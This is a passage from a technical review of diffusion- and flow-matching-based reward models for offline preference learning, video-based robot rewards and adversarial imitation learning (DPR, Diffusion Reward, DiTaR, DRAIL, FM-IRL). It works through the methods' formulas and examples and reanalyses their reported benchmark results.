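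Since the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between returns, votes also leave a constant undetermined. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that this is harmless if the constant raises every trajectory's return equally. A constant added to every *step* is harmless only if all trajectories are equally long. In the hopping and walking tasks below, a trajectory ends when the robot falls. If each good hop earns 0.2 and we subtract 0.3 from every step, each hop earns −0.1 and the best plan is to fall over at once. The Bradley-Terry loss on segments of equal length is the same with or without the subtraction.

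A transformer can replace the small network. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built one in *Uni-RLHF* that lets a step's reward depend on earlier steps and adds up the step rewards with weights instead of equally. They suspect this helps it pick out key events, which is closer to how people judge a clip.

### From segments to a step classifier

DPR drops the sum and treats every step from a preferred segment as a positive example and every step from a rejected segment as a negative one, so a pair of 25-step segments gives 25 of each. The reward model then has to classify each state-action pair as coming from a preferred or a rejected segment.

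The classifier is a small diffusion model with four hidden layers of 128 units and 10 noise levels. It works on the state and action, not on a reward. In the simplest kind of diffusion classifier, the denoising error becomes a probability through

D(s, a) = exp( −error(s, a) )

A denoising error of 0.1 gives 0.90, and an error of 2 gives 0.14. The classification loss lowers the error on steps from preferred segments and raises it on steps from rejected ones. If a diffusion model were trained only on good examples, nothing in its training would push it to denoise bad ones poorly, so the negative examples add information.

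The conditional variant, C-DPR, also gives the network the segment's label. A conditional classifier can measure the error on the same step twice, once with the label "preferred" (e₊) and once with "rejected" (e₋), and compare them:

D(s, a) = exp(−e₊) / ( exp(−e₊) + exp(−e₋) ) = σ( e₋ − e₊ )

With e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.8, the score is 0.62. Comparing the two errors matters most for unusual steps. An awkward pose that rarely occurs in the recordings may have an error of 1.5 under either label, so the simple formula gives it 0.22, as if it were bad, while the conditional formula gives it 0.5.

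Both versions produce a single number for each state-action pair. The "preference distributions" in DPR are distributions over the states and actions in preferred or rejected segments, not over rewards. If raters split evenly over a segment, its steps appear in both the preferred and rejected groups, and their scores move towards 0.5. A step that has no effect on the outcome gets the same score.

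### A good step in a rejected segment

A perfect step classifier outputs the fraction of a step's appearances that were in preferred segments. Its output for a step therefore depends partly on the steps around it.

Suppose a hopping robot makes two choices in each segment. A soft landing earns 1 more reward than a hard one, and a strong push-off earns 3 more than a weak one. A cautious policy, which usually lands softly and pushes off weakly, produced half of the recordings. An aggressive policy, which usually does the opposite, produced the rest. Raters compare random pairs of segments and always prefer the one with the higher total reward. A tie counts as half a win for each segment.

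| Segment | Share of recordings | True total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft landing, strong push | 10% | 4 | 95% |
| Hard landing, strong push | 40% | 3 | 70% |
| Soft landing, weak push | 40% | 1 | 30% |
| Hard landing, weak push | 10% | 0 | 5% |

Weighting the win rates by how often each segment occurs gives the soft landing a score of 0.43 and the hard landing 0.57. The classifier gives the worse landing the higher score because soft landings mostly occur with weak pushes. More data wouldn't help, since even a perfect classifier would give these scores.

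The Bradley-Terry sum handles this case correctly. Between two segments with the same push, strong or weak, the one with the soft landing always wins. A model that adds up step rewards can fit these preferences only by giving the soft landing the higher reward. DPR therefore discards some evidence about credit that the sum can use, even though it was designed to solve the credit assignment problem.

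The classifier's shortcut does less harm when one policy is better at everything. If the recordings mix an expert with a mediocre policy, most expert steps appear in winning segments, so rewarding steps that look like those in winning segments works fairly well. Three of DPR's nine test datasets for walking and hopping are mixtures of this kind.

### Scores with human labels

DPR's developers used comparisons that Yuan and colleagues collected from about 100 paid crowd workers, none of whom had experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. Workers could mark two segments as equal. Yuan and colleagues discarded labels from workers who did badly on a small set of expert-labelled examples, and on one driving task the remaining labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. The label sets were modest in size, and workers compared 2,000 pairs for each of five Atari games in the same collection.

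The main tests use three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D), with three sets of recordings for each. The "medium" set comes from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" comes from that policy's training, and "medium-expert" combines medium recordings with an expert's. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert.

Three offline algorithms then learned from each reward. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions outside the recordings, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids evaluating such actions, and TD3BC adds a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The developers ran five random seeds per task and tested each policy on 10 trajectories. These are the averages over the nine datasets:

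| Offline algorithm | Network | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| IQL | 72.4 | 75.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| TD3BC | 45.9 | 53.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 76.4 |

The averages here are calculated from the nine individual scores because some of the developers' published averages don't match them. For example, the published average for the transformer with IQL is 71.5, but its nine scores average 75.7. This correction reduces C-DPR's lead over the transformer from 7.8 points to 3.6.

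The second group of tests involves a simulated hand that twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. With IQL, the average score was 20 for the network, 21 for the transformer, 25 for DPR and 29 for C-DPR. Most of the improvement came from the pen task. The other two algorithms scored close to zero on average even with the true rewards, so their results on these tasks don't help compare the reward models.

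### Collapses explain much of the gain

With CQL, a single dataset supplies 42% of DPR's gain over the network. It is Hopper medium-replay, where the scores, with their standard deviations over seeds, were:

| Offline algorithm | Network | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.3 ± 0.4 | 1.8 ± 0.0 | 90.2 ± 1.0 | 82.6 ± 9.6 |
| IQL | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 88.8 ± 2.3 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 86.1 ± 1.5 |
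| TD3BC | 46.7 ± 21.5 | 87.1 ± 7.6 | 92.6 ± 2.1 | 90.7 ± 3.8 |

With IQL, the network's reward performs slightly better than DPR's, so it can hardly be useless, but with CQL the policy fails completely. Yuan and colleagues had already cited this combination of CQL, network and dataset as an example of policy collapse. The problem seems to be how the algorithm and the reward interact.

The undetermined constant may be part of the explanation. A Bradley-Terry reward can be higher or lower by the same amount at every step, which changes how much the robot gains by staying upright. A classifier's score can't shift this way, because a step that appears equally often in preferred and rejected segments always gets 0.5. But the constant can't explain everything, because HalfCheetah attempts don't end early and the network still scored only 59.5 there with CQL on the medium-expert recordings, against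 94.9 for DPR. An easy test would be to shift and rescale the network's rewards to match DPR's before training the policy, but the developers don't report one.

The baselines' scores can also vary widely from one set of runs to the next. With TD3BC on Hopper medium, the transformer reward scored 99.4 in Yuan and colleagues' three seeds and 22.4 in the DPR developers' five. Both teams ran both reward models, so each dataset has four baseline results. The best of the four averages 78.8 across datasets with IQL and 80.3 with TD3BC, each about a point below C-DPR. With CQL, it averages 64.0, which is far behind. Picking the best of four results favors the baselines, but DPR's main advantage with IQL and TD3BC still seems to be that it works more consistently.

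On Walker2D medium-expert, TD3BC averaged 70.8 with the network's reward and 109.8 with DPR. The standard deviations were 45.9 and 0.6, so some seeds must have failed badly with the network's reward.

C-DPR's advantage over DPR is less secure. With human labels, C-DPR led by 0.5 to 2.1 points. With labels from a script that picks the segment with the higher true reward, it fell about 5 points behind DPR under IQL (74.3 against 79.0) and TD3BC (73.6 against 78.3). The plain network came within about a point of C-DPR under both algorithms but trailed DPR by more than 5 points.

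### Diffusion or classification

Unlike the usual reward model, DPR classifies single steps instead of comparing summed rewards, and it uses a diffusion model to do so. Training an ordinary network on the same positive and negative steps would separate the effects of these two changes, but DPR's developers compared it only with Bradley-Terry models. They acknowledge that it is unclear why the diffusion approach does better.

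In theory, any sufficiently flexible classifier with unlimited data would learn what fraction of a trajectory step's appearances are in preferred segments. A diffusion model can therefore help only by generalising better from limited labels. In the experiments, policies improved as the number of diffusion steps rose to about 10, and 20 steps gave similar results. This suggests that a diffusion classifier needs several noise levels to work well, but it isn't evidence that diffusion classifiers beat ordinary ones.

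C-DPR has less room to improve a stronger offline method. Tu and colleagues' DTR, which uses an ordinary network as its reward model, averaged 81.5 on the same nine datasets, slightly more than C-DPR achieved with any of the three standard algorithms. When DPR's developers replaced DTR's reward model with C-DPR, the average rose to 82.5. Scores improved on all three Walker2D datasets, but the score on Hopper medium-replay fell from 93.0 to 81.0.

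### Testing the reward itself

A policy's score is an indirect test of the reward model used to train it. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that on many offline benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero or a constant worked about as well as using the true rewards, or better. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to a "survival instinct" in offline algorithms and uses robot-arm datasets on which random or constant rewards fail. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* checks its datasets with zero, random and reversed rewards before using them.

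DPR's experiments include no such control, so it's hard to know how much a score of 80 depends on the preferences. With TD3BC, policies trained on DPR and C-DPR rewards also score higher than policies trained on the true rewards. The developers suggest that the true reward function may be poorly suited to offline learning. They may be right, but then a higher policy score needn't indicate a more accurate reward.

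*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which presents a non-diffusion alternative to Bradley-Terry rewards, tests its inferred step rewards more directly by measuring their correlation with the true ones. This is reasonable on these tasks because the instructions to the human raters closely matched the built-in rewards. The paper also tests the method's robustness to labeling mistakes by flipping 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels. Both tests would suit DPR, and the landing example suggests a third test on recordings in which good and bad steps regularly occur together.

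No independent replication of DPR seems to have appeared by December 2026, and later work has approached credit assignment differently. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a few expert demonstrations and assigns credit to steps in a compared segment based partly on their similarity to those demonstrations. A soft landing could earn credit for resembling an expert's landing, even if the push-off that followed was weak.

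## Scoring robot behaviour with a video diffusion model

*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) needs only recordings of experts doing the task, whereas DPR relied on people to compare clips. It trains a video diffusion model on these recordings, which contain no actions or reward labels, and gives a robot more reward when the model's predictions of the next frame vary less. In the paper's tests, robots learned faster this way than with earlier video-based rewards. Later teams mostly got worse results from it, and newer systems have kept the video generator but replaced the score based on how much its predictions vary.

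### Few plausible futures, high reward

Imagine a model that has learned from many videos of an expert closing a door. Given two frames of a gripper moving steadily towards the door, almost all its predictions for the next frame will show the gripper slightly closer. Given two frames of the arm waving about somewhere the expert never went, its predictions will vary much more. Conditional entropy measures this variety. If the possible next frames have probabilities pᵢ, given the recent frames, it is

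H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

If one possible next frame has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the entropy H is 0.33, compared with 2.08 for eight equally likely frames. Diffusion Reward uses −H, so the first situation gets a higher reward.

Huang and colleagues tested whether generated videos vary less when they follow expert behaviour, using seven simulated tasks. They mixed random actions into the expert's behaviour, had the model generate videos from the resulting frames, and measured how much those videos differed from one another. The average perceptual distance was 0.017 for pure expert behaviour, 0.037 with 25% random actions and 0.065 with 75%. With only random actions it was 0.060, slightly lower than with 75%. Variety therefore separates expert behaviour from poor behaviour on average, but is less reliable for ranking poor behaviour.

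An earlier system, VIPER, also learns from expert videos, but its reward is the log-likelihood of the actual next frame. In the 90–10 case, VIPER's reward is −0.11 if the robot does the common thing and −2.30 if it does the rare one. The entropy reward is −0.33 either way, because it depends only on the frames so far. This means a bad move doesn't lower the reward until its result enters the frame history. But it also means an expert is penalised less for doing something unusual. When Huang and colleagues scored expert videos from outside the training set, likelihood rewards dropped sharply, while entropy rewards stayed close to their best level.

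### From video frames to a reward

A colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, which take up 98,304 bits. An image compressor called VQ-GAN replaces the frame with an 8 × 8 grid of tokens, each chosen from 1,024 learned codes. The grid takes up 640 bits, so generating a frame is much faster.

The model uses a discrete form of diffusion because tokens are categories, so it can't add a little Gaussian noise to them. Noise instead replaces tokens at random, and the network predicts the probabilities of the original tokens from the noisy ones and the tokens of the two most recent frames. To predict the next frame, the model starts from random tokens and denoises them in 10 steps.

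Computing the entropy exactly would mean adding up about 10¹⁹³ possible token grids. Huang and colleagues instead generate M possible next frames and average an estimate of their log-likelihood:

r_ce = (1/M) · Σ log [ p(z⁰, z¹, …, zᵀ) / q(z¹, …, zᵀ | z⁰) ]

Here z⁰ is a generated frame and z¹ to zᵀ are its noisier stages. The numerator is the probability of the whole denoising run under the model, and the denominator is the probability that ordinary noising would have turned the finished frame into those stages. The average log ratio would be a lower bound on the frame's log-likelihood if the stages came from ordinary noising. They come from the model's own denoising run instead, so the bound isn't guaranteed, and r_ce measures certainty only approximately. By default M is 1, so each reward is computed from a single generated frame.

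The scale of r_ce varies a lot between tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract its mean over the expert videos and divide by its standard deviation. A typical expert frame then earns 0, and a frame where the model is two standard deviations less certain than usual earns −2. The robot's full reward has three parts:

r = (1 − α) · r̄_ce + α · r_RND + β · r_task

The first is the standardised entropy reward. The second is an exploration bonus, random network distillation (RND). One network is trained to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network, and its error is large for images unlike those it has trained on, so the robot earns a bonus for reaching new situations. The third is the sparse task reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

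With α = 0.95 and β = 1, the entropy reward has a weight of 0.05. The one exception is a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where α is 0 because the exploration bonus encouraged the hand to drop the pen.

All three parts of the reward affect performance. On two difficult tasks with a robot hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, performance dropped when α was much higher or lower than 0.95. It also fell sharply without the task reward, though less on the door task, where opening the door is itself a new situation. Huang and colleagues think the entropy reward helps by narrowing the search. The exploration bonus rewards the robot for reaching any new situation, and the entropy reward favours those that resemble expert behaviour.

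### The original experiments

The main tests covered seven tasks from MetaWorld, where a simulated arm with a gripper does things like turning a dial, and three from Adroit, where a simulated hand has 18 to 28 controls. The training set had 20 expert videos for each MetaWorld task and 50 for each Adroit task. Every method learned policies with the DrQ-v2 algorithm and received the sparse task reward.

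Diffusion Reward beat the best baseline by 38% on MetaWorld and 35% on Adroit. The baselines were the task reward alone, the task reward with the exploration bonus, two versions of VIPER, and AMP, which trains a discriminator to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's. VIPER did worse than the task reward with the exploration bonus. Huang and colleagues suspect that VIPER's unscaled likelihoods outweighed the bonus, and standardising them improved its results.

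Diffusion Reward differs from VIPER in both the video model and the score, so Huang and colleagues also tried all four combinations of model and score on the door and hammer tasks. The diffusion model worked better than VIPER's transformer, and entropy worked better than likelihood as the score. They varied the number of denoising steps from 2 to 20 and got the best results at around 10, the same number that suited DRM.

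On five MetaWorld tasks absent from the training videos, robots also learned faster with this reward than with VIPER or the exploration bonus alone. The robots still received each new task's success signal, so the video model only had to distinguish competent from poor movement, without identifying the goal. Competent movement looks similar in many tasks. Across 15 unseen tasks, the reward gap between expert and poor behaviour was smaller than on the training tasks.

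### How much of a task the model sees

The video model predicts the next frame from the previous two. The MetaWorld recordings average 36 frames and the Adroit ones 22, so this window covers a small part of a task. Two frames show where the arm is, how fast it is moving and in which direction, but not what happened earlier. If the robot has to press a spring-loaded button and then return to its starting position, two frames of it back at that position look the same as two frames from before it pressed the button.

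A history of one or two frames worked best on the door and hammer tasks, and four or eight frames were slightly worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that with longer histories the model overfitted to the expert's trajectories. This is plausible because eight frames make up more than a third of an average Adroit video and may be enough to identify it.

Long histories may still be useful in other tasks. In the tasks tested here, the current image shows most of what matters, such as how far the door has opened. A task with hidden steps would be a better test of whether long histories help.

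Diffusion Reward gives little support to the claim that diffusion reward models capture long-horizon structure. Its video model scores each moment separately, whereas the definition in Xu and colleagues' survey requires modelling a whole sequence of rewards. A robot trained with Diffusion Reward can still learn long tasks because the reinforcement learning algorithm adds up rewards over future steps.

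### Predictable states and experts with choices

The entropy in Huang and colleagues' design comes from a model of expert behaviour. This is an implicit safeguard against giving a robot high rewards for standing still, which is very predictable. If experts never pause in a certain position, the model's predictions of what comes next there should have high entropy. But nothing in the training ensures high entropy for unfamiliar frames, because the training data contains none.

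Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, tested this by editing expert videos so that the robot appeared to stall, repeat itself or act out of order. They trained their own copy of Diffusion Reward and measured how its average reward changed:

| Edit to the expert video | Bridge (public robot dataset) | The team's own robot videos |
|---|---|---|
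| Duplicated frames | +0.9% | +6.8% |
| Looped segment | −0.6% | +7.4% |
| Backward drift | −1.1% | +7.0% |
| Shuffled chunks | −0.7% | −2.5% |

Duplicating frames, which imitates a stalled robot, raised the reward on both sets of videos. Turning the camera by 8° in MetaWorld videos changed the reward by 45%, although the robot's behaviour was the same. These percentages depend on where each reward's zero lies, so comparing them between methods is risky, but the increases for stalled and looping videos are still a bad sign.

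The task reward is important because a robot can also earn reward by staying where the model is unusually certain. If the model is one standard deviation more certain than usual at some position, staying there earns 0.05 per step, ignoring the exploration bonus, or about 4.6 over 250 steps with γ = 0.99. That is more than the robot would earn by finishing if it received the task reward of 1 only once. If it receives 1 at every step after success, finishing early gives a much higher return than staying put.

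The opposite problem arises when experts have several good options. If they pick up a mug by the handle half the time and by the rim the other half, the entropy just before the choice is at least ln 2, or 0.69, even though neither grip is a mistake. With eight equally common grips it would be 2.08, as high as for the lost arm in the first example. VIPER has the same weakness, since each of the two grips has a likelihood of one half and gets a reward of −0.69.

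Huang and colleagues don't test this case directly. Their MetaWorld experts follow a script and their Adroit experts are trained policies, so both probably vary less than people do. The closest test uses videos of a real robot hand picking up a bowl under human control, where the ten successful attempts received more reward than ten random ones.

One of their own results supports the objection. On two door-opening tasks, the reward fell near the end of the expert's attempt, just as it was succeeding. They suggest this is because the door's movement is hard to model. If so, the reward was measuring how hard the scene was to predict rather than how well the expert was doing.

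### Later tests of the same reward

Researchers have since used Diffusion Reward as a baseline for newer methods. In *TeViR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it without the task reward, and it failed to learn most of eight MetaWorld tasks within 2 million steps. On one task, closing a door, the robot learned the skill but later lost it. This agrees with the original finding that the method needs the task reward.

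Two other comparisons kept the task reward. One is from Li and colleagues' study, which introduces a method called DiTaR. The other is from *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents GenReward. The Walker and Hopper rows give total reward, and the other rows give success rates.

| Test | No learned reward | Diffusion Reward | New method |
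|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MetaWorld tasks | 56.8% | 13.1% | 94.3% (DiTaR) |
| 4 ManiSkill tasks | 74.6% | 30.8% | 87.5% (DiTaR) |
| Walker Walk | 640 | 28 | 782 (GenReward) |
| Hopper Stand | 646 | 776 | 821 (GenReward) |
| Adroit Door | 60% | 0% | 90% (GenReward) |
| MetaWorld Reach | 25% | 60% | 85% (GenReward) |

In four of the six rows, adding Diffusion Reward gave worse results than leaving it out. The first row is the most surprising, because its setup closely follows the original. The policies learned with DrQ-v2, the baseline without a learned reward kept the exploration bonus, and the entropy reward had its original weight of 0.05 on ten of the twelve tasks. Huang and colleagues had found that their reward beat this kind of baseline.

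The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, since only two of the twelve were among the original seven. Each team, including Huang and colleagues, also has more reason to tune its own method than its rivals'. A neutral replication on the original ten tasks would settle this, but none seems to exist. Until one does, it's safest to treat the 38% and 35% gains as results for those tasks and settings.

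DiTaR's developers also tested the rewards on a real robot arm. They relabelled the same 150 demonstrations with each reward and trained a policy on each version. The policy trained with Diffusion Reward succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, compared with 5 for VIPER and 25 for DiTaR.

### From certainty to plans and progress

None of these newer systems uses entropy as its reward. Several have the video model generate a plan and then reward the robot for following it. Chen and colleagues' TeViR takes the first image and a written instruction, such as "close a window", and generates eight frames covering the whole task. The robot gets a higher reward when its camera images resemble a frame in the plan, and a higher one still for reaching later frames in order. The reward's horizon is therefore much longer than one frame. Chen and colleagues report a 49.1% gain in average success on MetaWorld without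 any task reward.

With this approach, a bad plan produces a bad reward. When TeViR's developers replaced 12.5% of the frames with irrelevant or misplaced ones, its success rate at closing a window fell from 96.7% to 56.7%. *GenFlowRL* (2025) tries to avoid depending on whole generated videos by generating only the motion of the relevant objects and rewarding the robot for matching it.

GenReward was less sensitive to flaws in the generated videos in one test. It compares the robot's recent video with a generated one and also rewards actions likely to lead to a chosen goal frame. On a pick-and-place task, it scored 796 with normal generated videos and 574 with videos in which objects teleported, compared with 454 for the built-in reward alone.

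A single plan also shows only one way to do a task. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan at two levels of strictness. Its method, DEG, accepts a loose match while the arm approaches an object, since many routes work, and gives a separate reward for close matches, which matter most during contact. It needs three to five expert videos per task to adapt a large video generator. Without any task reward, DEG beat all the baselines, including Diffusion Reward and TeViR where results were available, on 10 of 12 MetaWorld tasks.

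DiTaR is closer to the original idea, because it still asks how well behaviour fits a model of expert video. It scores the clip that actually occurred, using a flow-matching model's prediction error eₜ, and rewards the change in fit over four steps:

rₜ = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋₄)

If a robot stalls at a steady fit of 0.9, a reward based on the fit gives it 0.9 at every step, while a reward based on the difference in fit between steps gives it 0. Learning was faster with the difference on several tasks, but the two versions did about equally well on turning a dial. In the video-editing test, duplicated frames lowered DiTaR's reward by 21% on Bridge and 26% on the team's own videos.

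DiTaR also compresses video in a way meant to discard details irrelevant to the task, such as lighting. Replacing this with ordinary compression cut its MetaWorld success rate from 94.3% to 67.2%, so much of its advantage over Diffusion Reward may come from the compression method. Unlike in the original history test, earlier frames mattered, and DiTaR made little progress on a handle-pulling task without its five-frame history.

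*Dream2Reward* (2026) predicts what successful change should look like, then compares that prediction with what the robot did. *ViVa* (2026) adapts a pretrained video generator to predict a value directly, using the generator's knowledge of how scenes change but not its certainty.

Many other recent systems estimate progress, often with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. As *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) explains, such a model has to determine where the current image falls within the longer task, which two frames of history may not show. But progress estimates can mislead a robot too. In the DiTaR comparison, the progress estimator ReWiND raised success on MetaWorld from 56.8% to 65.2% but lowered it on ManiSkill from 74.6% to 55.0%.

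Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. They didn't test Diffusion Reward, which their survey places in an earlier line of work, and they argue that predicted observations describe what is probable, not whether the robot has done the task. The best models were good at picking the most complete attempt from a set, but none reliably detected when a robot lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall score for judging the direction of progress from a single camera, but detected only 36% of setbacks. When elapsed time and real progress diverged, most models' scores tracked elapsed time.

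None of the 27 could indicate when the camera view was inadequate for a judgement. Entropy might be more useful for detecting this than it has been as a reward. A score that changes by 45% when the camera turns slightly is a poor measure of the robot's behaviour, but it could be used to detect footage unlike anything in the training data.

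## Rewards from comparing two denoisers

A reward based on a single denoiser trained on expert video can penalise good behaviour just because it is hard to predict. A second denoiser, trained on ordinary behaviour, can correct for this, because the difference between the two denoisers' errors estimates how much more typical a video is of expert behaviour than of ordinary behaviour.

Researchers have compared two denoisers to recover rewards from robot recordings, train robots by imitation and judge generated videos. The strongest results come from systems that learn the difference directly. Subtracting the errors of two separately trained models is harder to justify. All these rewards become unreliable for behaviour unlike anything in either model's training data.

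### From two errors to a likelihood ratio

The weighted denoising error, summed over all noise levels, gives an upper bound on an item's negative log-likelihood. If we treat this bound as an estimate for both an expert model E and a base model B, then subtract, we get

log( p_E(x) / p_B(x) ) ≈ Σₜ wₜ · ( e_B(x, t) − e_E(x, t) )

Here e_E and e_B are the two models' average squared errors on item x at noise level t, and wₜ are the weights from the bound. A value of 1.5 means x is about 4.5 times as likely under the expert model as under the other. With perfect denoisers and infinitely small noise steps, the bound equals the true value, so the formula is exact.

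Suppose expert robots walk at 2 metres per second on average and ordinary robots at 1, and both groups' speeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At ᾱ = 0.5, a perfect denoiser for speeds centred on μ has an expected error of 0.25 + 0.25 · (x − μ)² at speed x.

| Speed | Expert model's error | Base model's error | Base minus expert | True log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
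| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

At this noise level, the difference is half the true log ratio, and the weighted sum over all levels gives the full log ratio. The expert model alone has the same error at speeds 1 and 3 because both are equally far from its average speed. The comparison ranks speed 3 above speed 1 because ordinary robots rarely walk at speed 3.

In *CANDOR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar problem in images. They had an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, produce 16 images for each prompt, then measured how well it could denoise them. A low error mostly meant that the image was simple, for example with a flat background. They treated low error as confidence, which had a correlation of about −0.75 with image complexity. When one image followed the prompt better than another, the better one had the lower error only 48% of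 the time on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement, and 51% on a test of written text.

Classifier-free guidance requires a generator that can denoise with or without a prompt, so one network can supply both denoising errors. Lee and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the two errors, log e(without prompt) − log e(with prompt), so any factor that multiplies both errors cancels. This log ratio picked the better image 60% of the time on GenEval and 63% on the text test.

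The difference mattered more in training. When the plain error was its only reward, the generator learned to make simpler images, and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.47. When the comparison was the reward, its GenEval score rose to 0.71 and its text score rose from 0.63 to 0.70.

### Fitting a reward to two planners

An earlier method compares the denoisers' outputs instead of their errors. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, looked for the reward that would steer an ordinary planner so that it behaved like an expert one. Both planners are diffusion models of trajectories. A denoiser's output gives the gradient of the log-density, which is the direction in which a noisy trajectory becomes more probable:

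∇ log pₜ(x) = −ε̂(x, t) / √(1 − ᾱ)

Reward guidance adds the gradient of a reward ρ to this direction. The guided base planner matches the expert if ∇ log p_B + ∇ρ = ∇ log p_E, which means

∇ρ = ( ε̂_B − ε̂_E ) / √(1 − ᾱ)

As the noise falls to zero, ρ becomes log(p_E / p_B) plus a constant. In the walking example the gradient is 1 at every speed, so ρ = x plus a constant. The true log ratio is x − 1.5, but the gradient would be the same whatever the constant was.

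Because the denoisers are imperfect, the difference between their outputs may also not be the gradient of any function. Following that difference could then raise the reward at every step and still lead back to the starting trajectory. Nuti and colleagues therefore train a separate network ρ to minimize the squared error between its gradient and the difference. Once trained, ρ always gives the same reward for the same trajectory, and scoring no longer requires either denoiser.

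The first test used mazes, with one expert planner for each of eight goals in four layouts. The base planners moved between random points. The recovered reward peaked at the expert's goal in 78% of cases.

On the simulated walking and hopping robots, steering a weak planner with the recovered reward raised its average score from 27.8 to 32.4. Most of the gain came from Walker2D, where the score rose from 28.2 to 38.4. Steering with a discriminator of the same size, trained to tell expert trajectories from base ones, left the average at 27.8. The recovered reward also raised the score of a better planner that was not used to fit it from 71.4 to 78.8, compared with 75.7 for the discriminator. In theory, the exact reward would turn the weak planner into the expert. The gain of only 4.6 points suggests that the method recovered only part of the difference between the two, or that guidance did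 not fully apply it.

The last experiment compared Stable Diffusion with a version whose sampler steers away from harmful content. The recovered reward was over 90% accurate at identifying which version had produced an image. In the batches that Nuti and colleagues inspected, the images with the highest rewards were harmless, and those with the lowest were typically disturbing or hateful. But the 90% figure doesn't measure how well the reward detects harm, because any other consistent difference between the two versions would also affect the reward.

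### Telling an expert from a learner

Imitation learning can use the learner itself as the base model. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator D estimates the probability that a step came from the expert. The learner earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's, and the discriminator keeps training on the learner's latest behaviour. If p_A is the learner's distribution, the best possible discriminator is D = p_E / (p_E + p_A), so

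log D − log(1 − D) = log( p_E / p_A )

Adversarial imitation thus already rewards a likelihood ratio, and a denoiser only changes how the system estimates it.

*DiffAIL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a single denoiser and sets D = exp(−error), the same formula as the simpler version of DPR. Training lowers the error on expert steps and raises it on the learner's. With one expert trajectory, DiffAIL reached an average best return of 6,292 on Walker2D, while GAIL reached 1,943. However, the error no longer measures likelihood. A step that the expert and the learner take equally often should have D = 0.5, which requires an error of 0.69 no matter how easy the step is to denoise.

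Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, considered a design closer to DRM, in which a diffusion model would generate the label "expert" or "learner" for each step. They rejected it because policy learning often needs tens of millions of rewards, each of which would take many denoising steps. Their system, DRAIL, gives the label to the denoiser as an input and compares its errors under the two labels:

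D = σ( e_A − e_E )

C-DPR uses the same formula, with "preferred" and "rejected" in place of "expert" and "learner". DRAIL trains the denoiser with the standard classification loss, which depends only on the difference between the two errors. Adding 5 to both errors would not change the loss, so neither error needs to be a good estimate of likelihood.

*SD2AIL* (2025) keeps DiffAIL's formula, and *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to score the change from one state to the next.

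### FM-IRL's teacher and student

*FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces DRAIL's diffusion model with flow matching. Its "teacher" supplies the reward, and its "student" is the policy.

The teacher is a small network with four hidden layers of 128 units. Write x for a step (its state and action) and z for random noise. Flow matching draws a straight line from the noise to the step, xₜ = (1 − t) · z + t · x, and the network v predicts the line's direction, x − z. Its average squared error defines a distance for each label c:

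d_c(x) = E‖ v(xₜ, t | c) − (x − z) ‖²

The label is 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner. Wan and colleagues estimate each distance from 100 random draws of t and z, though they also allow a single draw during discriminator training. A softmax, which turns numbers into probabilities, then gives a discriminator of the same form as DRAIL's:

D = σ( d₀ − d₁ )

The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which undoes σ and leaves

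r = d₀ − d₁

A step with a distance of 0.4 under the expert label and 1.0 under the learner label has a D of 0.65 and a reward of 0.6.

With the standard discriminator loss, which the paper gives in its background section, d₀ − d₁ estimates the log ratio. The method section prints a different loss, which minimises log(1 − D) on expert steps and log D on the learner's steps. Where expert and learner steps overlap, this loss has no minimum and drives D towards 0 or 1, so it can't produce the ratio.

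The student is an ordinary small network that tries out actions and learns from the reward. The teacher also influences it directly by generating expert-like state-action pairs. For each pair, the student receives a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its own action in that state and the generated action. This penalty has a weight of 2 in the main experiments.

These are the results from four random seeds. The flow policy learns only by copying recorded actions, so it doesn't practise.

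| Task | GAIL | DRAIL | Flow policy | FM-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-goal (success) | 64.7% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
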